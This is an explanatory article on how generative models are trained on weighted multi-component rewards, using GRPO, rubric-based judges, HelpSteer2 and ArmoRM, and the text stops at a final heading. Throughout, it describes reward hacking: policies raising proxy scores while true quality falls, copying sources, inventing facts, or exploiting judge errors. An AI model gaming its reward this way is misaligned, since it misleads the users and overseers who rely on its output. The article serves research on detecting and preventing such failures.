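# Rewards built from several weighted scores: how generative models are trained on them, and how a total score can be gamed

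## What is a multi-component reward, and how does a model learn from one?

A multi-component reward is a score used to train a generative model, made by combining separate scores for several aspects of an answer. For example, a designer training a language model to write research summaries might score each summary on accuracy, coverage, clarity and format, give each score a weight, and train the model to raise the weighted average. Designers use such rewards when a task has no answer key. Software can check a sum or run a program against its tests, but it cannot check the quality of a summary in that way, and a summary can be clear but inaccurate. Most published experiments train open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and use other models as graders, so their results may not apply to larger systems or to human graders.

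### Learning from scored text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Training changes those probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict example answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes both stages in terms of a multiplier on each token's update. The multiplier is always 1 in these stages, so the model learns to imitate every token in the training text with equal weight.

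Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has written itself, and the multiplier varies. A positive multiplier makes the text more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size determines how much the likelihood changes. In each round, the model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several responses, which differ because it draws its tokens at random. A judge, usually another language model, scores each response. The training algorithm converts the scores into multipliers and adjusts the policy, which then writes the responses for the next round. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on medical and scientific questions. Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored them.

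### From several scores to one number

Each separately scored aspect of quality is a component, and the full list of a response's component scores is its reward profile. The component scores may come from a rubric (a list of weighted requirements that a judge checks off) or from a model that rates particular attributes. With scores r₁ to rₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the usual aggregate score is the weighted average:

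R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights so that rewards stay comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. They also point out that ordinary answer checking is a special case of the formula, with one component, a weight of 1, and a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the research summary is scored with weights of 0.4 for accuracy, 0.3 for coverage, 0.2 for clarity and 0.1 for format. Summary A is accurate but thin and a little rough. It scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 on the four components, so its total is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.68. Summary B covers everything, reads well and has perfect formatting, but much of what it states is wrong. It scores 0.35, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 0.14 + 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.69. The less accurate summary gets the higher total because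 its weighted score is 0.22 lower on accuracy but 0.23 higher on the other three components combined.

The four scores have to be combined because a response is one string of tokens, and training can only raise or lower the probability of that string. A is better on accuracy and B is better on everything else, so the separate scores don't settle which summary should become more likely. Choosing the weights means deciding how much coverage makes up for a loss of accuracy. With a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.3 on coverage, a gain of 0.4 in coverage exactly offsets a loss of 0.3 in accuracy.

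### The group and the advantage

Many of the experiments with multi-component rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each response with the others in its group, meaning the other responses to the same prompt. The result is the response's advantage:

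advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy has written A, B and two weaker summaries, C and D. Their four totals have a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of about 0.079.

| Summary | Accuracy (0.4) | Coverage (0.3) | Clarity (0.2) | Format (0.1) | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | +0.89 |
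| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.69 | +1.01 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.57 | −0.51 |

The update pushes A and B up and C and D down. B gets the strongest push upward although it is the least accurate of the four, and C and D become less likely although both are far more accurate than B. In the basic form of GRPO every token of a response also receives the same advantage, so B's false statements get as much reinforcement as its headings. (The method has two brakes. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a narrow band in any one update, and it can charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model. Neither brake depends on which component earned the reward.)

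Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. Dividing by the sum of the weights therefore has no effect on the advantages within a group, because all its responses share the same weights.

The same is true of some variants of the weighted average that look different. Rubrics can contain penalties (criteria with negative weights). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) lowers the total when a response commits the fault, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and sets negative totals to zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant factor and an added constant, so GRPO converts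 them into the same advantages, except when the floor at zero gives several bad responses the same total.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small gaps between totals. If the group held only A and B, their advantages would be −1 and +1 whether B led by 0.01 or by 0.8. A lead of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the judge's scoring, would therefore push the policy towards B as strongly as the larger lead. Larger groups reduce this effect because the standard deviation reflects the spread of all their totals (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, though groups of 8 and 16 are common in later work). When all the totals in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards, however much the reward profiles differ.

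### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The aggregate score is a proxy: a measured number that stands in for the quality somebody actually wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective would give. That test suits GRPO well. A judge that overrated every summary by 0.2 would do no harm, because the group mean would rise by the same 0.2. The harm comes from responses in the wrong order, like A and B. (Whether B really is the worse summary is something the formula cannot settle. A designer who meant the weights literally would have to accept B. Most people who rely on a summary in place of the paper would not.)

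In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. They proved that if every randomised policy is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. (If the true reward is constant, no proxy is hackable.) So almost any reward for a language model is hackable in principle, though training may never lead to the worse behaviour. Experimenters tend to use the term more loosely, for any case in which the proxy rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls.

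The general pattern has an older name, Goodhart's law. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), a review of the British monetary authorities' troubled experience with the approach to managing money they adopted in 1971, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities.

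*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applied the idea to objectives in machine learning, which can look highly correlated with success at a task until strong optimisation breaks the correlation. This could happen to the summaries. Before training, the clear and tidy texts that a policy writes may well be the accurate ones too. Training then searches for high totals anywhere, including among kinds of text that the untrained policy rarely wrote. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical course in which the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then drops as the proxy keeps rising.

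Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately produced the effect in simulators. In one, a policy controlled a car merging onto a busy highway. The aim was to keep commutes short, but the policy was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Smaller policies let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp to keep highway traffic moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute because the stopped car's passenger was stuck. Five of the nine faulty rewards they built caused the true reward to fall.

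### Three possible faults

When the total goes up and the answers get worse, the designer needs to know where the fault lies, because the repairs differ.

A component's score may be wrong. Suppose the judge gives B 0.8 for accuracy because its statements are at least on the right topics. B's total rises to 0.87, which is no longer close to A's. The weights did not cause this problem, and a more careful judge would fix it. The highway reward had a similar fault, because average speed was a bad measure of something the designer was right to care about.

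A reward can also lack a component it needs. None of the four components measures whether the summary is short, so a policy that pasted in the whole paper would get full marks for accuracy and coverage, and possibly for the rest. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. This proxy reward scores cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (0 points), although the owner would prefer the two rooms. An omission doesn't always cause harm, though. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the proxy never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

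Finally, every component may be sound but the designer may have combined them badly. B can beat A even when all their scores are correct and no component is missing. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that this is a distinct kind of reward hacking, because it does not require any component to be invalid. Adjusting the weights may not solve the problem. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.40 to 0.42, and shrinking the others in proportion, gives A the higher total, but a summary with B's polish and an accuracy of 0.38 would then beat A.

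Pan and colleagues' simulator experiments give a rough idea of how much harm wrong weights do on their own. In the main comparison, one of the four rewards with the right terms but the wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or too little of the right thing. A second misweighted reward, in an Atari game, did harm once training ran for long enough. Nine rewards in four simulators are limited evidence, and none of them involved a language model.

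To tell these faults apart, an experimenter has to change one part of the reward and hold the others fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, take the same responses and the same rubric and compare the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger ones. They call any gap between the two verifier failure, because it must come from the judging. They then compare strong judges who have the rubric with strong judges who have none, and attribute the disagreements to the rubric's design. But this second comparison cannot separate a missing criterion from a bad rule for combining the verdicts, because a judge without a rubric has neither problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an experiment that can separate them by keeping every criterion word for word and changing only how the verdicts are turned into a number. That experiment found that the combining rule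 alone could shift the result, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed rubrics that leave too much out.

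## How do designers split quality into scored components?

The research-summary reward has four components: accuracy, coverage, clarity and format. Designers must also decide what each score measures and what produces it. They have three main options: train a model to rate every response on the same few attributes, write a program that checks something mechanical, or write a rubric for each prompt and have a judge mark each criterion as met or not met. Many rewards combine these methods.

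### Why designers split the verdict

The usual alternative to scoring components separately is a single overall judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the policy trains on that prediction. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list legibility and control among the reasons to split up the judgment. With a single score, a designer cannot see why a response did well or make one aspect count for more.

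People also agree more readily about narrow questions. DeepMind tested this with Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) split the aim of a helpful, correct and harmless agent into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters judged a set of dialogues both against the specific rules about harm and against one general rule that forbade harmful statements of any kind. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. However, at least 19 of the 566 dialogues in which people tried to provoke a breach of the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered.

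Sparrow's reward was the sum of a score for how much people would prefer the response, the average of the rule scores, and program checks for validity and conciseness. Training on the preference score alone made the responses more popular but increased rule violations. Including the rule scores reduced the violations.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) splits the reward by type of error and by location in the text. People marked the faults in a language model's answers to questions about supplied passages, and the researchers trained three reward models on these marks. The first scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the second the factual accuracy of each sentence, and the third the completeness of the whole answer. Given two answers, the completeness model picked the one that people considered more complete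 70.9% of the time. A model trained on overall preferences matched people's choices only 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that overall quality is vaguer and more subjective than a specific fault.

Adjusting the weights gave some control over the result. Halving the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with the others unchanged, made the answers nearly 50% longer, more complete and more accurate, but less relevant. The components also counterbalanced each other. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of its source passages, and its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Without the factual model, it gave short, direct answers and invented many of the facts.

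### Attributes rated by a trained model

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) scores responses on five fixed attributes. About 1,000 people rated the responses from 0 to 4 on each attribute, with at least three raters per response. The final dataset contains 21,362 responses.

| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 | Rater agreement | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
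| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | No errors, nothing necessary missing | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Words a child can follow | Reads like the work of an expert | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long, wordy or full of detail | 0.55 | 0.06 |

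(Agreement is again on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.)

The researchers turned the ratings into a reward by adding a small layer to a large language model. The layer takes the model's internal state at the end of a response as input and outputs five numbers, one for each attribute. Training brings these numbers close to the human ratings. The trained model can then score any response to any prompt in one pass.

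Complexity and verbosity scores describe a response without grading it. The rating guidelines include a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. A designer who uses the verbosity score therefore has to decide whether to reward or penalize it. Wang and colleagues collected verbosity ratings so that a reward model could learn to separate length from quality. A model trained only on which of two responses people preferred may learn to favor length itself, because longer responses tend to be more helpful.

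The other attributes overlap. Correctness includes completeness, so it combines the accuracy and coverage of the research-summary example. Its scores are also almost interchangeable with those for helpfulness, so a designer who gave correctness and helpfulness a weight of 0.3 each would in effect give about 0.6 to one quality. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so they seldom separate one response from another. When every response in a GRPO group gets the same coherence score, the component has no effect on the advantages.

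### Checks by program

Some components need no judgement. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against its tests, count words, or confirm that a response has the required headings. For images, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, mention detectors that look for the requested objects and character recognition that reads the text in the picture. (These tools are trained models themselves, so they make mistakes, but each has a narrow task.)

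Simple programs take little compute and always give the same response the same score. Persuasive wording that leads a judge to accept a wrong answer has no effect on a word count. But a program measures only what someone wrote into it, which may differ from the quality the designer had in mind. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, raters can give two responses of the same length different verbosity scores, because the right length depends on the question. A word count would score them the same. For the research summary, a program could confirm that there are four headings and fewer than 300 words, but not that the text under each heading belongs there.

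### Rubrics written for one prompt

A rubric written for a single prompt can include requirements specific to that prompt, such as a particular drug dose, which fixed attributes and simple programs can't cover. Its criteria are usually marked either met or not met. Shan and Shao point out that such checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and that scales with a description for each level are a compromise between detail and consistency.

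The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models handle conversations about health. Over 11 months (*Health-SCORE*, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and a judge decides on each one separately. A response earns points for each positive criterion it meets and loses points for each fault, and the result is divided by the total of the positive points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). Suppose a conversation has positive criteria worth 10, 7 and 5 points and a fault worth −8. A response that meets the first two and commits the fault scores (10 + 7 − 8) / 22, or 41%. Without the fault it would score 77%.

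Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across conversations, including one about sending people to emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians graded 29,511 model responses against these consensus criteria, so researchers can use these grades to test how well a judge's verdicts match those of doctors. Even physicians' criteria do not always have a clear yes-or-no answer. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed 200 of the consensus cases and kept only criteria with a clinically meaningful pass or fail. They removed criteria about style, such as conciseness, and eight cases were left with no criteria.

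### Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench was built to test models, and paying physicians to write rubrics for a whole training set would be slow. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, had language models write them. Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a good rubric:

- It should rest on expert knowledge of what a correct answer contains.
- It should cover many aspects of quality, including the mistakes people commonly make.
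- It should mark some criteria as more important than others, so that facts outweigh style.
- Each criterion should make sense on its own, so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge.

A strong model used the question and a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, 7.5 on average, for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The model was GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. It also labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turned these labels into numerical weights.

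One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours to correct dangerously acidic blood. The essential criteria are that the response uses the right formula and that it recommends about 150 milliequivalents. An important criterion is that it explains why the doctor should start with only part of the 780 milliequivalents the formula gives. The response can also meet an optional criterion by mentioning that the patient's test results indicate severe acidosis.

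The researchers then trained their policy, the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO for 300 steps. They tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In additive aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted average of the marks. In holistic aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Holistic aggregation gave the strongest results overall.

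The clearest test of what rubrics add used HealthBench. The researchers trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and held back another 1,000 for testing, changing only the source of the training signal between runs.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| A judge's plain 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
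| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric rows, the judge gave a single overall rating. The 35.9% therefore supports giving the judge a list of specific requirements, but it is little evidence for or against adding up separate scores.

Some of the gain could come from knowledge that the rubric's writer has and the judge lacks, but spelling out the requirements before grading seems to help even when the writer is no expert. In a related set of runs, Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no bigger than the policy, wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and the trained policy still reached 31.9%. Reference answers added a few more points, and with them the model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

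HealthBench favours rubrics somewhat because it also grades with them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored higher in testing too. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids both problems. The holistic rubric reward beat the plain rating there by up to 7% in relative terms, a smaller gain than the 31% on HealthBench.

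### Why generic rubrics did worse

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one short rubric for every prompt. Its four equally weighted criteria were correct information, a full answer, concise writing and practical help. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, and the researchers' explanation is that generic criteria leave out what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes it is likely to cause.

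A specific rubric supplies some of the expertise the judge would otherwise need. In the bicarbonate question, deciding whether a response "contains correct information" requires knowing the safe dose, but checking whether it recommends about 150 milliequivalents only requires reading it. The generic rubric was also about half as long as the average specific one, which may account for some of the difference. Shan and Shao note that a prompt-specific method depends on the reliability of whoever or whatever writes the rubric. If the rubric gives the wrong dose, the judge will reward responses that recommend it.

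The same mechanism should help small judges most, because they have the least knowledge. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the training judge, replacing plain ratings with rubric-guided ones raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, close to the 27.9% that GPT-4o-mini achieved with rubrics. But with the 14-billion-parameter version of the same judge, rubrics made almost no difference (24.9% without, 25.0% with).

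Rubrics also show why a response got its score, but only to the people running the training. Scale AI, where the researchers worked, writes in its account of the method that rubrics help a model learn why a response is good. But the policy learns only from the combined score, so it can learn those reasons only from how the score varies across many responses.

### Asking for content and forbidding it

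Presence criteria require a response to include something (e.g. "recommends seeing a doctor"), and absence criteria require it to leave something out (e.g. "does not recommend unnecessary antibiotics"). A policy can satisfy the first kind by writing more and the second by writing less. An empty response would meet every absence criterion but no presence criterion. Glaese and colleagues make the same point about an agent that always replies "I can't answer that", which is harmless but not very useful. If a rubric has only presence criteria, nothing in it discourages a response that includes everything.

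Absence criteria are harder to write because the writer has to guess what mistakes a bad response might make. A reference answer supplies only the facts a good one should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, pitfalls made up only 13% of the medical criteria, and removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to catch the policy's errors. By comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Physicians write more absence criteria, which make up about 30% of the HealthBench criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?*

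For image generation, Ban and colleagues made the two kinds into separate components. They work at Arena Intelligence, which runs a leaderboard where people vote between images from different models. Their reward has four parts:

- **Preference:** a model trained on about 5 million of these votes predicts how much people will like the image.
- **Faithfulness:** a judge answers about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt on whether the requested objects, attributes and styles are there.
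- **Constraints:** the same judge answers two or three questions per prompt on whether the image has avoided unwanted additions.
- **Hack detectors:** the judge looks for specific tricks that earlier training runs had produced, such as garbled text that nobody asked for.

The designers added the last three components because, when they trained an image model only on predicted preference, the predicted score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

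Some prohibitions make sense only for certain prompts. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy if the picture includes a woman or some flowers, so the constraint questions count only for prompts that call for strict obedience. One of the detectors looks for excessive photorealism, which is a fault in a cartoon but not in a portrait meant to look like a photograph. Excessive photorealism is also hard to judge from one image, so the judge compares the new image with one the untrained model made from the same prompt.

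The wording of an absence criterion also has to match the sign of its weight. HealthBench describes the fault and gives it negative points. Its instructions, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), tell the judge to answer "not met" to the criterion "Is overly verbose" when a response is concise, so the response loses no points. *Health-SCORE* uses both wordings in one list. One criterion describes a fault, "Includes unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice", while another describes the absence of one, beginning "The answer does not recommend". An answer of "met" therefore indicates a fault under the first criterion and good behaviour under the second.

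A mismatch between a criterion's wording and the sign of its weight can reverse the reward. An example rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards*, on the solubility of boric acid, gives a weight of −1 to the pitfall that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" a certain rule applies. Taken literally, this would deduct a point from every response that avoids the mistake. For the training runs, Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and gave them positive weights.

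## Who or what sets the weights?

The weights determine how much gain in one component makes up for a loss in another, so setting them all equal is also a choice. Designers have set weights by hand, asked experts for them, and fitted them to data on which responses people prefer.

### Weights set by designers and experts

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues set the weight of each of the language model's labels by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They say that sums with fixed weights offer more control than a holistic rating, but warn that they are hard to tune and "can be brittle".

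Other weights would have been about as easy to defend. The model that wrote the rubric on sodium bicarbonate also generated suggested weights: 5 for each essential criterion, 3 or 4 for the important ones, 2 for the optional one and −1 for the pitfall. On that scale a pitfall counts a fifth as much as an essential criterion, while on the researchers' scale it counts nine-tenths as much. The balance also depends on how many criteria of each kind there are. This rubric has two essential criteria and three important ones, so on the researchers' scale the important ones together (2.1) outweigh the essential ones (2.0).

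The labels may not have mattered much to training, though. A policy trained on rubrics without labels scored 38.8% on the 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, compared with 37.2% for one trained with labels. Gunjal and colleagues call such differences minimal.

In HealthBench, physicians set the weights by assigning points to each criterion. They can make one criterion worth ten times as much as another for a particular patient, whereas the widest ratio in *Rubrics as Rewards* is about three to one. A criterion's share still depends on the rest of the rubric. Ten points are 45% of the positive total in a rubric worth 22 points, but 20% in one worth 50. In Gunjal and colleagues' runs with physicians' rubrics, the judge gave one overall rating, so those runs don't show how the points would work in a sum.

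### Weights fitted to a benchmark

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia combined HelpSteer2's five attribute scores into one number using the weights that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better response the higher total. The researchers searched for weights in steps of 0.01 for each of two reward models, one built on Nemotron-4 340B and the other on Llama 3 70B. They then used a sum with fewer terms to train policies.

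| Attribute | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model | Weight when training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | – |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | – |

Verbosity gets a negative weight in both searches, although the raters' verbosity scores had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). This is possible because a fitted weight reflects what a score adds to the other four. When two responses have equal scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, the shorter one is presumably more often the preferred one in RewardBench.

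The fitted weights are not a reliable ranking of what matters. The weight on helpfulness is more than twice as large in one model as in the other, even though both models learned from the same ratings. This is probably because helpfulness and correctness scores are nearly interchangeable, so the search can shift weight between them with little loss in performance. Their combined share of the positive weights is much more stable than the share for helpfulness alone. Together they get 53% in the larger model and 59% in the smaller, while helpfulness alone gets 15% and 27%.

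The second decimal place of the weights hardly matters either. For the 340B model, searching in steps of 0.1 lowered the RewardBench score by 0.1%, using whole numbers lowered it by 0.2%, and using helpfulness alone lowered it by 1.0%. Even the small losses from coarser steps probably overstate the benefit of a finer search, because Wang and colleagues measured them on the same benchmark they had used to choose the weights.

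For training, the researchers dropped complexity and verbosity from the sum. They report that the shorter sum best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the five-weight search on the same benchmark. A weight on verbosity would have been crude anyway, because a linear sum cannot express a preference for the middle of a scale. With a weight of −0.33, every cut in length raises the total, down to a one-word answer, unless another component falls. In a separate method, the researchers instead gave the policy target values for each attribute. Targets of 2 out of 4 for complexity and verbosity produced better responses than targets of 4.

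### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights give each score the same relative importance for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that this is too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a harmful answer and for little when someone wants help with algebra. Their reward model, ArmoRM, sets the weights separately for each prompt.

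It starts from an existing reward model, built on Llama 3 8B and trained to predict preferences. The researchers froze that model and added a linear layer like HelpSteer2's, but with 19 outputs instead of five. They fitted the layer by regression to ratings from eight datasets, after converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the outputs are the attributes of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Five come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 rated, and five more concern code. The last four are a safety verdict and three general quality scores.

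Some of ArmoRM's outputs overlap. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both have a helpfulness score, for example, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept both because HelpSteer's 200 human raters and UltraFeedback's rater, GPT-4, followed different guidelines. Each training response has ratings only from its own dataset, and the regression ignores the missing ones. The code outputs were therefore trained only on a dataset of code, but ArmoRM computes them for every response, including poems.

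Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. The next stage can only assign weights of zero or more, so it could not have cancelled this bias. The researchers therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

They choose each λᵢ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. If λ for helpfulness were 0.4, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.5 would get a corrected helpfulness score of 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The correction acts as a negative weight on verbosity, as in Nvidia's sum, but its size varies with the prompt. The correlation is zero only over UltraFeedback as a whole, and may not be zero for one kind of prompt or for the texts a policy writes once training has changed it.

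A small gating network then picks the weights. It reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. To train it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues used ten datasets of paired responses and kept the rest of the model frozen. For each pair, training raises

σ(β × (R_chosen − R_rejected))

where R is a response's total, β is a scaling factor that the network learns along with the weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The better the totals match the recorded choices, the higher this probability.

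Suppose there are only three components, already corrected for verbosity. One person asks how to open a neighbour's locked door, and the gating network gives weights of 0.2 to helpfulness, 0.2 to correctness and 0.6 to safety. Another has lost the key to their own shed, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy writes the same two responses to both. (In ArmoRM the component scores would also depend on the prompt. Here they stay the same, to isolate the effect of the weights.)

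| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Total, neighbour's door | Total, own shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to picking the lock | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Advice to call a locksmith | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The guide has the highest score for the shed but not for the neighbour's door. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the guide's rise from 0.54 to 0.84 would have no effect if the other responses' scores rose by the same amount. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is still a weighted sum, so a high score on one component can compensate for a low score on another.

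To test the gating network, Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced it with a single set of fitted weights for all prompts. The RewardBench score fell from 89.0 to 84.9, not far above the 83.6 of the reward model they started from. Most of the drop came from telling a great response from a good one (76.8 with gating, 62.3 without) and from reasoning (97.3 with gating, 92.5 without). The fixed weights did slightly better on easy chat prompts. With gating, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM almost matched Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, which scored 89.3. These scores measure how well a model ranks finished responses, and the paper's experiments do not train a policy on ArmoRM.

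The chosen weights can look odd. For the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?", ArmoRM's documentation page lists the three largest as 0.199 on code complexity, −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on UltraFeedback's score for following instructions. The question has nothing to do with code. Training only required the totals to put each pair in the right order, so the network could use any output that helped, whatever its label. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* points out that the ArmoRM paper validates only the final total.

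### What later reward models kept

Nvidia stopped using the weighted sum within months. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a newer base model and found that a reward model that output only a helpfulness score reached 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.4 for one that output all five attributes. The paper adds that a single output removes the need to choose weights and the worry that attributes might conflict. The five-attribute model was slightly better at telling great responses from good ones (85.5 against 84.2).

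Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' final model started from the helpfulness score, then learned from people's direct comparisons, including how strongly they preferred one response, and reached 94.1. A designer with only this one score can no longer penalize length separately, and the best policy trained on it wrote responses averaging about 2,200 characters, up from 1,729. That policy also did well on a test that corrects for length, which the team takes as a sign that the extra text was useful.

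*Steerable Pluralism* (2025), by contrast, keeps HelpSteer2's five attributes but drops the fixed configuration. It uses the attributes to define many preference targets and tests how well a model can be steered towards each. Researchers still routinely study ArmoRM. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, compares it with a model that has a single output.

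### Do the exact weights matter?

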